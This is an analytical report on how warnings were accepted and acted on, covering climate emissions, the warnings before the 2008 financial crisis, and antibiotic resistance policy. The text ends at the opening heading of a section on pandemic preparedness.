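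The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), which has the newest figures for CO2 alone, projects that emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 percent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Some of that fall is probably temporary, because the conflict in Iran has cut oil use. Deforestation and peat fires have more than offset the fall, so total CO2 emissions will rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. Katz-Rosene (2026) points out in *Humanity will emit more CO2 in 2026 than any year before* that this is a record, and that emissions are running above even the "High" path in the newest set of scenarios for climate models, so assumptions about future emissions are still a weak point in climate projections.

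The concentration of CO2 in the air will reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54 percent above the pre-industrial level. It was about 356 in 1992, when governments signed the UN climate convention, so nearly half of the increase has come since then.

The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024, the hottest year recorded until then, was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. Single years can be unusually hot, and long-term average warming is closer to 1.4°C. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments had promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. UNEP now says that warming will exceed 1.5°C, though it could later fall back to that level. In the best remaining scenario, warming would peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, with about an even chance of success.

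Delay has also made the task harder. According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of UNEP's summary, countries that started in 2019 could have stayed within about 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit by cutting emissions by 5.0 percent a year. Starting from 2025, they would need to cut emissions by 5.7 percent a year, and temperatures would still peak higher. They would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century. Apart from planting forests, the removal methods now in use offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap* (Shah, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the UNEP report, blamed the situation on decades of delayed cuts.

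### How much climate policy has achieved

The record is much better than if everyone had ignored the warning. Dawn reports that the world was heading for about 4°C of warming when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. UNEP now expects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than analysts expected ten years ago. In 2026, solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 percent in the decade before.

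Policy also helped make the technology cheap. Germany paid generous prices for solar electricity in the 2000s, when it was still expensive, and China subsidised the factories that then lowered the price of panels. The Global Carbon Project finds that half of the emissions the world now avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles are in China, which also produces 32 percent of global fossil emissions.

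The fall from 4°C may overstate the progress, though. Some of the old high forecasts assumed an enormous expansion of coal, and Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that the most extreme of them had never been a likely outcome. If they are right, part of the fall comes from correcting those assumptions. Recent progress is also uneven. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered the forecast for current policies to 2.8°C, from 3.1°C the year before, but the 2026 forecast is no lower. The forecast that assumes countries keep all their pledges has risen from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

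By a rough calculation, existing policies and technology would prevent only about half of the forecast damage. In Nordhaus's model, damage grows with the square of warming, so 2.8°C of warming would do 49 percent of the damage of 4°C. If the world was heading for 3.5°C instead of 4°C, existing policies and technology would prevent about 36 percent. Both estimates depend on governments keeping their current policies for the rest of the century.

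Holding warming to 2°C would prevent about three-quarters of the damage expected at 4°C. In UNEP's scenario for staying below 2°C, emissions must fall by about 24 percent between 2025 and 2035. If countries keep all their current pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 percent.

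## How far the warnings before the 2008 financial crisis were accepted

Governments almost certainly accepted the warning about climate change, since they endorsed the main findings of climate science in a treaty. Several economists and regulators described the main mechanisms of the 2008 financial crisis years before it happened, but it is much less clear that anyone with the power to prevent it believed them.

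American house prices peaked in July 2006. As they fell, subprime borrowers (those with weak credit records) defaulted in growing numbers, and securities built from their mortgages lost much of their value. Banks could not tell which of their rivals held the losses, so they stopped lending to each other. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the worst economic crisis since the 1930s followed.

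### The mechanisms that the warnings described

A bank is highly leveraged when it has borrowed most of the money it used to buy its assets. At the end of 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its own capital and owed $383.6 billion, so a 3 percent fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out that capital. Leverage tends to grow in a boom, because lenders lend more against houses and shares when their prices are rising, and the new lending pushes prices up further.

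Borio and White (2004) described this process in *Whither monetary and financial stability?*, which they presented to central bankers in August 2003 at Jackson Hole, the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Wyoming. Both worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They argued that the danger could grow even when inflation was low, because a central bank that watched only inflation would see no reason to raise interest rates.

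Borio and White also offered a gauge that signalled a crisis when the ratio of credit to output was 4 percentage points above its trend and share prices were 60 percent above theirs. In data on 20 countries from 1974 to 1999, it signalled 11 of 15 banking crises three to five years ahead and gave false signals only 1 percent of the time. But the thresholds were derived from the same crises used to test the gauge. It also left out property prices, which they thought at least as important as share prices, so it would probably have missed the American housing boom. They did warn that households were borrowing heavily against rising house prices, but they gave no date for a crash.

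Short-term funding makes leverage more dangerous. Bear Stearns was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight, and had to persuade its lenders every day to renew the loans. If lenders refuse, a bank has to sell assets at once, which lowers prices and weakens other banks that own the same assets. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned at Jackson Hole that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks.

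*Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) was mainly about pay. It argued that the way fund managers and bankers were paid gave them reason to take "tail risks", which bring a steady profit in most years and a huge loss in a rare one. For example, a fund manager might sell insurance against a rare event for $3 million a year, with a 5 percent chance each year of having to pay out $80 million. The fund would lose $1 million a year on average, but there is a 77 percent chance that it would pay out nothing for five years. A manager who keeps a fifth of the profits would then have earned $3 million and a reputation for skill.

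Brooksley Born, who chaired the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, worried about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else or on whether a borrower repays. Banks traded many of them privately, so regulators did not know who owed what to whom. In May 1998 her agency published a list of questions about whether this market needed more disclosure and oversight. Ten years later the insurer AIG needed a government rescue, largely because it had sold derivatives that insured mortgage securities and could not pay what it owed on them.

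Around 2000, Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, privately suggested to the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, that the Fed send examiners into the lending companies that banks owned. His main worry about the mortgages was that families would lose their homes, but he also saw benefits in subprime lending.

In 2006 and 2007 central banks published lists of weak points in the financial system. The Bank of England's list included unusually cheap credit for risky borrowers, high household debt and the growing importance of a few large, complex banks. In January 2007 Jean-Claude Trichet, president of the European Central Bank, told investors to prepare for some asset prices to fall.

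### Four degrees of acceptance

People who say that "everyone knew" about the coming crisis may mean any of four things:

- **Heard:** the warning reached people able to act.
- **Believed by analysts:** specialists thought it true, whether or not they could do anything about it.
- **Endorsed by an institution:** an organisation adopted it as its official view.
- **Believed by those with power to act:** the people who could change the rules or stop the lending thought it true.

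A warning can reach one of these degrees of acceptance without reaching the others. In the summer before the crisis, the Bank of England had endorsed several of the relevant warnings, but only a separate regulator, the Financial Services Authority, had the power to set British banks' capital or cash reserves. Borio and White had foreseen this difficulty in 2003, when they wrote that central banks and regulators might agree on much of the diagnosis while each thought the other was better placed to act.

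### How officials received the warnings

All of these warnings reached senior people, and several got a detailed reply. Kohn (2005), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, answered Rajan in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*. He drew on what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", the belief that private interest and new technology would generally serve the public well in a stable economy. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper "largely misguided". He compared financial innovation to progress in transport, which makes some terrible accidents possible but leaves travellers much better off.

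Born met stronger opposition. The day her agency published its questions, Greenspan, the Treasury secretary Robert Rubin and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission jointly expressed "grave concerns", fearing that the questions would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed under huge derivative positions, the kind of event she had in mind. Congress still suspended her agency's power to make new rules on these contracts the next month, and in 2000 it exempted most of them from regulation.

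Greenspan turned down Gramlich's idea too. He later said that small lenders were too numerous to police and that trying to do so might reduce credit to poorer borrowers. The Fed also had legal authority to write rules for all mortgage lenders. HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* quotes the later US inquiry calling the Fed "the one entity empowered to do so". The Fed did not adopt such rules until July 2008.

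Borio and White had a somewhat better reception. They noted that the Bank of England had held back from cutting interest rates in November 2002 partly because it feared feeding the housing boom. But most central bankers thought they could not identify a dangerous boom reliably, or stop one without causing a recession. Borio and White took these objections seriously, and added that a central bank that stopped a boom would face the preparedness paradox, because people would see only the wealth they had lost. That prospect discouraged officials from trying.

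Many officials accepted part of the argument but not its conclusion. Greenspan said in June 2005 that there was "froth" in some local housing markets and that prices there were unsustainable. By mid-2006, newspapers and magazines across America were discussing the end of the housing bubble. But people could believe that house prices would fall without believing that the fall would bring down large banks. In March 2007 Greenspan's successor, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the trouble in subprime lending would probably be contained.

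### Doubts inside the IMF

The IMF monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn its member countries about dangers. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examined why the IMF had failed to do so and found that its staff had identified many of the right risks. In 2005 the IMF's financial stability report named complacency as the most important risk for markets in good times, and described a shortage of ready cash as a "blind spot".

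A team of IMF experts came even closer in a 2006 background paper for talks among five large economies. They pointed out that banks in several countries were heavily exposed to American mortgages through securities, and that nobody knew where the risk had ended up, so losses could spread from one institution to another. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found no follow-up to these concerns.

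The IMF's public message stayed optimistic. In April 2007 it forecast that world growth would "continue to be strong", and its reports on individual countries were no gloomier. In early 2006 its staff noticed that British banks were relying more on borrowing from markets, but still called the banking system one of the strongest among advanced economies. In 2007 Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank that raised most of its money in those markets, needed emergency loans from the Bank of England.

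The IMF Independent Evaluation Office also found that Rajan's speech had no influence on the IMF's work programme. Rajan was the IMF's chief economist but had spoken in a personal capacity. Staff most often said they had thought his scenario improbable, and some mentioned rivalry over who should lead on financial questions. By the cost-loss rule, a low probability was a poor reason to do nothing, because Rajan had warned of very large losses and checking his argument would have taken only some economists' time.

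The evaluators blamed several causes:

- **Groupthink:** most staff were macroeconomists who shared the belief that markets would correct themselves and that advanced countries did not have big financial crises.
- **Silos:** departments did not share what they knew. In one survey, almost half of respondents in the departments that covered individual countries said that they seldom or never used the financial stability report.
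- **Careers:** several senior staff members thought that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", whereas agreeing with the prevailing view carried no penalty even if it proved wrong.
- **Deference to large members:** staff saw limits to how far they could criticise the IMF's biggest shareholders. "You're owned by these governments", one said.

IMF staff and managers told evaluators that the United States had not openly pressed them to change their message. However, between 2004 and 2007 it declined repeated requests for a full IMF review of its financial system. The IMF also ran a regular exercise to find countries at risk of a crisis, but it covered only emerging markets. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell rich countries that they were on the list. When staff later applied a new version of the exercise to data from 2006, it rated the United States, Britain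 and Iceland as high risk, but its designers already knew about the crisis.

In a formal response, IMF staff disputed parts of this account (IMF, 2011). They argued that "groupthink" is as much a description of the failure as an explanation. Staff had arguably considered the contrary views but wrongly judged the mainstream evidence to be stronger. They also lacked data on what banks held off their balance sheets. In the response, staff warned that if the IMF were determined never to miss a crisis, it would list every possible risk and governments would stop listening.

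Both accounts are compatible with disbelief, but the evaluators also found some signs of belief. In 2005 one member of the IMF's Executive Board called the good conditions "the calm before the storm" and asked for urgent action. In 2006 most internal reviewers and many Board members doubted the official claim that financial innovation had made banks more resilient, though they could doubt this without believing that a crisis was coming. The IMF's confidential briefings were largely as optimistic as its public statements, which is strong evidence that its leaders were not hiding what they believed.

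### The American inquiry and its dissents

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to find the causes of the crisis, concluded in January 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable. Leaders of finance and government had "ignored warnings", according to KUNC's *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis, Report Concludes* (2011).

Only the six Democratic appointees on the commission voted for this conclusion. The R Street Institute (2018), a free-market think tank, describes the result as three separate reports. The majority mainly blamed too little government intervention. Three of the four Republican appointees, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, listed ten essential causes and rejected weak regulation as too simple an explanation. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy for encouraging risky loans.

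In KUNC's *The Crisis Reports* (2011), Keith Hennessey raised the most important dissent, saying that the crisis was "certainly not foreseen" and that he did not know whether anyone could have foreseen it. His claim that nobody foresaw it is too strong, given what the IMF's experts wrote in 2006. But his doubt about whether anyone could have is reasonable, because officials in 2005 heard many forecasts, and some were wrong. Forecasters often predicted a collapse in the dollar, which the IMF treated as the main danger. The collapse did not happen, and the dollar became a safe haven in the crisis.

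The majority's finding also does not show whether leaders believed the warnings. The crisis could have been avoidable because the Fed had the power to restrict bad mortgages, even if nobody at the top of the Fed thought those mortgages threatened the banks. The commissioners did agree about the quality of the lending. PBS's *Financial Crisis Commission Strikes Some Common Ground* reports a figure from the majority on mortgages that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. In 2005, 68 percent of those made by Countrywide and Washington Mutual required little or no proof of income.

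### Why people who saw the danger kept lending

The clearest evidence that the warnings were believed comes from inside lending companies. According to the inquiry, executives at Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, recognised by September 2004 that many of the company's loans could have "catastrophic consequences", but they kept making them. Countrywide sold most of its loans to investors, and a lender that tightened its standards would have immediately lost customers to rivals.

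Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, described the same pressure in July 2007. He told the *Financial Times* that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company buyouts, though people often quote the remark as proof that bankers knew about the mortgage crisis. He later told the inquiry that no bank could credibly have withdrawn from the buyout loan business on its own.

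Mortgage securities did far more damage to Citigroup, and Prince seems not to have seen the danger in them. He told the inquiry that if someone had reported $40 billion of top-rated mortgage securities to him, it would not have caught his attention. Richard Bowen, a senior manager at the bank, had been warning colleagues since 2006 that many of the mortgages it bought were defective. But he did not write to the bank's top executives until November 2007, the month Prince resigned.

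Borio and White asked in 2003 whether a bank manager could reasonably be expected to accept "a sure loss of market share in a boom" in the distant hope of regaining it in a slump. Rajan made a related point about herding. A manager who makes the same mistake as everyone else usually keeps the job, but one who leaves the market two years early has to explain two years of poor results. Many investors in Michael Burry's fund demanded their money back before his 2005 bet against subprime mortgages paid off.

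These incentives would operate even if every banker believed the warnings. They also make disbelief more comfortable, so it is difficult to tell from bankers' behaviour at work whether incentives or disbelief drove it. The economists Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong checked by looking at what 400 people in the mortgage-securities business did with their own homes. If they had expected a crash, they should have sold or put off buying. They did neither, and some bought larger houses during the boom.

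### How much of the case was disbelief

| Warning | Heard | Believed by analysts | Endorsed by an institution | Believed by those with power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born on derivatives, 1998 | Yes | By some | Partly: her agency asked questions but proposed no rules | No |
| Gramlich on subprime lending, from 2000 | Yes | By some | No | No |
| Borio and White on credit booms, 2003 | Yes | By some | Partly, by a few central banks | Mostly not |
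| Rajan on pay and frozen markets, 2005 | Yes | By a few | No | No |
| IMF experts on mortgage securities, 2006 | Barely | By their authors | No | No |
| Central bank stability reports, 2006–07 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a list of risks | Only in part |
| Countrywide executives on their own loans, 2004–05 | Yes | Yes | Internally | Yes, for one company |

Officials mostly did not believe the warnings before the 2008 crisis. Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that he was "in a state of shocked disbelief" that banks had not protected their own shareholders. Officials have a reason to plead ignorance after a disaster, but what they said and did before the crash mostly supports his account. They listened to the warnings and gave reasons for rejecting them, and better evidence might have changed their minds.

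Policymakers' response after the crash also suggests that they had failed to act mainly because they did not believe the warnings. In 2010 Congress required traders to put standard derivatives through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and demand security from both. The same year, international regulators agreed that banks should hold more capital and more ready cash. They also created an extra capital buffer for booms, guided by a version of the credit gauge that Borio had helped to develop. But reform often follows disaster, and the crash also weakened the banks' political resistance, so belief was probably not the only thing that changed.

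Only a minority of the warnings were accepted, mainly within firms. Countrywide's executives believed that their loans were dangerous, and Prince believed that the buyout boom would end badly. Both carried on because they would have lost business immediately if they had stopped alone. Their conduct is useful evidence of what people do after they believe a warning. The Federal Reserve's failure to act is much weaker evidence of this because its leaders never accepted that the banking system was in danger.

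## Antibiotic resistance and the gap between endorsing a warning and paying for action

Hardly anyone influential has denied that bacteria become resistant to antibiotics or that this is dangerous, whereas most leaders did not believe the warnings before the 2008 financial crisis. Scientists have known about resistance since the 1940s, and governments have repeatedly endorsed the warning. People have argued instead about how many will die and how much of the problem comes from farms.

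### Fleming's warning and how resistance spreads

Fleming (1945) warned in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, that people might take too little of the drug, which he had discovered in 1928. Scientists could easily make microbes resistant in the laboratory with doses too small to kill them, and the same thing had occasionally happened in patients. He imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little. The surviving bacteria infect his wife, who dies of pneumonia because penicillin no longer works on them.

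Fleming may have seen the danger even earlier. In an interview with Imperial College London, Bill Frankland, a former student aged 106, remembered Fleming predicting in 1936 that doctors would overuse penicillin. A memory more than 80 years old is weak evidence, though, and penicillin was not yet a usable medicine in 1936.

Fleming said that a small dose could "educate" bacteria, but no single bacterium learns anything. Resistance spreads by natural selection:

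1. A large population of bacteria often includes a few that can survive a drug, because of a chance mutation or because they carry a gene for an enzyme that destroys it.
2. The drug kills most of the others.
3. The survivors multiply with little competition, and their descendants inherit the resistance.
4. These bacteria spread to other people. Many can also pass resistance genes to other species on small loops of DNA called plasmids.

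Suppose one bacterium in a million is resistant, and each course of treatment kills 99.9 percent of the others but none of the resistant ones. About one in a thousand is resistant after one course, about half after two, and almost all after three. Resistance usually spreads more slowly than this, because the immune system kills both kinds and resistance often slows a bacterium's growth, but it can still spread quickly. The bacteriologist Mary Barber found that by 1948 more than half of the staphylococcus samples at one London hospital were resistant to penicillin.

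Fleming's advice to "use enough" covers only part of the problem. Even a full dose kills harmless bacteria in the gut and leaves resistant ones that can cause disease later or pass on their genes. Unnecessary treatment is therefore at least as dangerous as underdosing, and doctors now often prescribe shorter courses than they used to.

### Official endorsements from 1969 to 2024

In the 1950s and 1960s, British farmers fed healthy animals small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. After outbreaks of resistant salmonella in calves, the government asked a committee under the biologist Michael Swann to investigate. In 1969 the committee recommended that farmers stop using penicillin, tetracyclines and other medically important antibiotics as growth promoters.

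The government accepted this, and the rules changed in 1971. But vets could still prescribe the same drugs to prevent disease in healthy herds, and farmers could still buy other growth promoters. One of these, avoparcin, was a close relative of vancomycin, which hospitals came to rely on when other antibiotics failed.

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its first global strategy against resistance in September 2001. The strategy recommended many measures but came with little money, and governments had no duty to carry it out. In 2015 WHO's members adopted a global action plan and agreed that each country should have its own plan within two years.

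The British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the economist Jim O'Neill to work out what antibiotic resistance would cost and how to stop it. O'Neill's review ran from 2014 to 2016 and helped bring the subject to the UN General Assembly. In September 2016, all 193 member states adopted a declaration in which they recognised the threat and promised national plans, but they set no numerical targets for deaths or drug use.

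A second declaration, in 2024, did set targets for 2030. WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH's *Implementing the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a joint progress report by the international agencies for health, food, the environment and animal health, lists them. They include:

- 10 percent fewer deaths associated with resistant bacteria.
- Funded national plans in at least 60 percent of countries.
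- At least 70 percent of the antibiotics people take coming from WHO's "Access" group, which suit common infections and are less likely to drive resistance.
- A "meaningful" reduction in the quantity of antimicrobials used in farming and food production.

An early draft had called for a 30 percent cut on farms, but negotiators removed the number.

### How many people resistance kills

The best estimates come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project, which published two large studies in *The Lancet*. The first, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), drew on 471 million individual records or samples and covered 204 countries and territories. Many poor countries had little or no data, so the researchers used statistical models to fill the gaps.

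Researchers counted deaths in two ways. Deaths *attributable* to resistance would not have happened if the same infections had responded to the drugs. Deaths *associated* with resistance would not have happened if the patients had had no infection. The second number is much larger because many of these patients would have died even of a treatable infection.

Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, extended the estimates and added forecasts.

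| Period | Attributable deaths | Associated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.27 million | 4.95 million |
| 2021 | 1.14 million | 4.71 million |
| 2050 (forecast) | 1.91 million | 8.22 million |
| 2025–2050, total (forecast) | 39.1 million | 169 million |

Deaths attributable to resistance were already a little over a million in 1990, when the world had far fewer people, and the toll has not risen sharply since. *The Global Impact of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance*, a commentary on the second study, notes that these deaths have fallen by more than half among children under five since 1990 and risen by 80 percent among people over 70. Vaccines, cleaner water and better care prevented many infections in children, including resistant ones. The forecast rise comes partly from ageing populations.

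The UN's target for deaths is also less demanding than it sounds. A 10 percent cut from the 2019 figure would mean about 4.46 million deaths a year associated with resistance, and almost half of that cut had already happened by 2021, three years before governments set the target. Part of that fall probably came from measures against COVID-19, which also reduced other infections.

O'Neill's review gave a much higher figure, warning in December 2014 that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050 and cost the world a total of $100 trillion in lost output. These estimates came from scenarios by RAND Europe and KPMG, and included resistant HIV and malaria as well as bacteria. One scenario assumed that infections would double and resistance would rise sharply.

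Marlieke de Kraker, Andrew Stewardson and Stephan Harbarth objected in 2016 that the data were too poor to support any global figure, and that people were quoting the 10 million without its uncertainty. GRAM's forecast of attributable deaths in 2050 is less than a fifth of O'Neill's number. GRAM also assumes no dramatic new effort, which weakens the defence that O'Neill's review described what might happen if nobody acted. Its forecast of 8.22 million associated deaths is closer to O'Neill's number, but includes people whom working antibiotics would not have saved.

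The dispute makes little difference to whether governments should have acted. O'Neill estimated that his whole programme would cost about $40 billion over ten years. Suppose the economic loss were only $1 trillion, a hundredth of his estimate, and lay 30 years away, and the programme would prevent half of it. With a 3 percent discount rate, acting would still be worthwhile under the cost-loss rule if the chance of the harm were above about 20 percent. Governments had signed declarations that treated the harm as already under way.

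### Endorsement, plan, budget and result

After endorsing a warning, a government can write a plan that lists what it intends to do and pass a budget that sets aside the money. The intended result is less resistance or fewer deaths. Only a budget, or a law that officials enforce, counts as commitment.

Countries report their progress in an annual survey, and 186 of WHO's 194 members answered in 2024.

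| Step | Countries in 2024 | Share of 194 members |
|---|---|---|
| Had a national plan | 170 | 88% |
| Were carrying it out | 124 | 64% |
| Had costed and budgeted the plan and were monitoring it | 54 | 28% |
| Had specific money for it in the national budget | 18 | 9% |

Of the 18 countries in the last row, 16 were high-income and two were upper-middle-income. No poorer country had a line in its national budget. Yet 42 percent of the low-income countries that answered said they had costed and budgeted their plans, so a costed plan can be little more than a request to donors.

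The last row probably understates what governments spend. A country can pay for infection control through its ordinary hospital budget, and WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH infer that many of the 124 countries carrying out their plans were using other funds. But governments grade themselves in this survey and have some reason to do so generously.

WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries had antimicrobial resistance plans by 2026, up from 79 in 2017. Only 22 percent reported both the necessary funding and full implementation, or 42 countries according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026). This may be progress since 2024, but WHO and its partners rewrote the questionnaire in 2025, so the two surveys are hard to compare. Meeting the UN's 60 percent target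 would take about 117 countries, or 75 more in four years.

Fleming feared the day when anyone could buy penicillin in a shop. Today 172 countries report laws on the prescription and sale of antimicrobials for people, but in many of them pharmacies still sell antibiotics without a prescription. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) cites a study from August that found persistent overuse in 72 percent of the countries and territories with data.

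Results are worse still, even where governments have money. EU countries agreed to cut resistant infections with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium, by 5 percent from their 2019 level by 2030. Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026) reports that these infections had instead risen by 72 percent by 2025. Resistant *E. coli* infections were supposed to fall by 10 percent but rose by more than 16 percent. Most EU countries have had plans and working laboratories for years, so a shortage of money for planning can't be the whole explanation.

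### Why patients overuse old antibiotics and companies avoid new ones

An antibiotic helps the person who takes it and slightly harms everyone else. Suppose a course for a mild sore throat is worth $10 to the patient, because it might shorten the illness, and adds $20 to the future cost of resistance. In a country of 60 million people, the patient's share of that $20 is a fraction of a cent. Taking the drug is worthwhile for the patient, but the country loses $10 overall. A doctor who refuses to prescribe it may also lose the patient to another doctor, or miss the rare case that is serious.

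In Fleming's story, the harm fell on Mr X's wife, so he had good reason to be careful. In reality, it usually falls on strangers, often years later, and nobody can trace it to one prescription. Farmers and whole countries face the same collective action problem.

Making antibiotics harder to get would also do harm. Many people in poor countries die of treatable infections because they can't get the right drug in time, and a strict prescription rule can cut off a village that has a pharmacy but no doctor. That is one reason the 2024 target is for which antibiotics people use, rather than how many.

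The market for new antibiotics fails for a different reason. Doctors should reserve a new drug for infections that nothing else can treat, so that bacteria are exposed to it as rarely as possible. But companies earn more by selling more. If a drug costs $1 billion to develop and 10,000 patients a year take it at $5,000 each, it brings in $500 million over ten years, half of its development cost. Selling it to ten times as many patients would make it very profitable, but bacteria would also become resistant to it sooner.

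Public health officials wanted new antibiotics for resistant infections, and the American company Achaogen developed one, plazomicin, for resistant urinary infections. US regulators approved it in June 2018, but sales that year were under $1 million, and the company filed for bankruptcy the following April.

### What the remedies achieved

The EU banned avoparcin on farms in 1997 and all remaining antibiotic growth promoters in January 2006, 37 years after Swann's report. Denmark acted earlier and kept better records than most countries. Its total use of antibiotics in animals fell by about half between 1994 and 2001, although vets treated more sick piglets afterwards. In Danish chickens, the share of the gut bacterium *Enterococcus faecium* that was resistant to avoparcin fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 6 percent in 2000.

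In Danish pigs, resistance to avoparcin hardly fell until farmers also stopped using tylosin, another growth promoter. The bacteria carried the genes for resistance to both drugs close together, so tylosin kept selecting for both. Banning one drug at a time can therefore achieve little. WHO reviewers estimated that Denmark's full ban on growth promoters raised the cost of producing a pig by only about 1 percent. They found it much harder to show that the ban benefited human patients.

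Most countries have since followed. WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH report that 112 of 157 countries no longer used antimicrobials as growth promoters in 2023, while 34 still did. Antimicrobial use per kilogram of animal fell by 5 percent worldwide between 2020 and 2022, though it fell by 23 percent in Europe and rose by 43 percent in the Middle East. Total use may still grow as people eat more meat. WHO's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026) warns that use in farming and food production could be 29.5 percent higher in 2040 than in 2019.

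British farmers went further than the EU rules required. Sales of antibiotics for farm animals, adjusted for the animals' weight, fell by nearly 60 percent between 2014 and 2022. O'Neill had recommended national targets, and the government adopted one that farmers met two years early. Each branch of farming then set its own targets, and supermarkets and certification schemes pressed farmers to meet them. A farmer who cut back was at less of a disadvantage because competitors were cutting back too.

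Britain also tried to fix the market for new antibiotics. Since 2022 the health service in England has paid a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year for each of two drugs, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam, no matter how few patients need them. Selling more no longer earns the companies more, and doctors can hold the drugs back without bankrupting the companies that make them. In 2024 the government extended the scheme to the whole United Kingdom and raised the maximum fee to £20 million a year.

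The subscription has kept both drugs available, but companies had already developed them, so its results don't yet establish whether such payments lead to new ones. Britain accounts for only about 3 percent of world spending on medicines. If Britain paid £10 million a year for a new antibiotic and every other country paid in proportion to its spending on medicines, the drug would earn around £330 million a year, which would probably interest large companies. Most countries make no such payments. A similar American bill, the PASTEUR Act, was introduced in 2020 and failed to pass in three successive Congresses.

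### Money, new drugs and the evidence panel in late 2026

The number of antibacterial drugs in clinical trials fell from 97 in 2023 to 90 in February 2025, and WHO classed only 15 of them as innovative, according to SCI (2025), a British society for the chemical industry. Five of those 15 work against at least one of the bacteria that WHO considers most critical. These totals may exaggerate the decline, because Nature (2025) links the drop to a WHO ruling that some of the drugs were not innovative.

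Earlier-stage research is more active, with 232 programmes in progress, but 90 percent of the companies involved are small firms. These firms can easily run out of money before a drug reaches patients, and the large companies that might have bought them have been leaving the field. In May 2026, WHO still described the pipeline as stagnant and blamed underinvestment and weak incentives.

In November 2026 the Novo Nordisk Foundation promised $60 million over four years to CARB-X, a Boston-based partnership that funds early development (CARB-X, 2026). Grants like this help a company start work on an antibiotic, but they don't give it a reason to expect a profit at the end. The British subscription is meant to provide that reason.

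Public funding is under pressure too. In 2025 the British government decided to stop paying for the Fleming Fund, which had helped poorer countries build laboratories to track resistance. Fletcher reports that the UN bodies leading the work face budget cuts and doubts about their leadership. In Africa, only a third of national plans include costs, budgets and monitoring, according to the continent's public health agency (allAfrica, 2026).

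Ministers met in Abuja, Nigeria, from 6 to 8 December 2026 for a long-delayed conference to follow up the 2024 declaration. The draft agreement called for governments to fund work on resistance through their routine budgets and noted that only about 10 percent of national plans had adequate funding. Adebowale-Tambe (2026), in *AMR*, describes the resulting Abuja Compact as commitments on domestic financing and stronger accountability. By the standard of this report, the compact is another endorsement until governments include the money in their national budgets. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made much the same point in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), saying the challenge was "no longer simply to recognise antimicrobial resistance as a global threat".

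The conference also launched the Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance, which the 2024 declaration had called for. The panel will have 30 experts on human, animal and plant health, food, the environment and economics, according to *New AMR scientific panel aims to turn evidence into action*, published by CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. Better evidence helps when governments don't know which measures work, or what they would cost in a country with few laboratories. But governments have accepted the basic warning for decades, and a panel can't make them fund the measures they have already endorsed.

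The European Commission has pledged €2.5 million to the panel over three years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pledges €2.5m to global fight against deadly drug-resistant infections* (2026). The full pledge is about a fifth of what England may pay for one antibiotic in a year.

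## Pandemic plans that did not become capacity

Governments did more about pandemics than about antibiotic resistance. Many wrote detailed plans, bought stockpiles and rehearsed their response. But when COVID-19 spread from China in early 2020, much of what they had prepared was out of date, too small or meant for a different disease.

### The warnings before 2020

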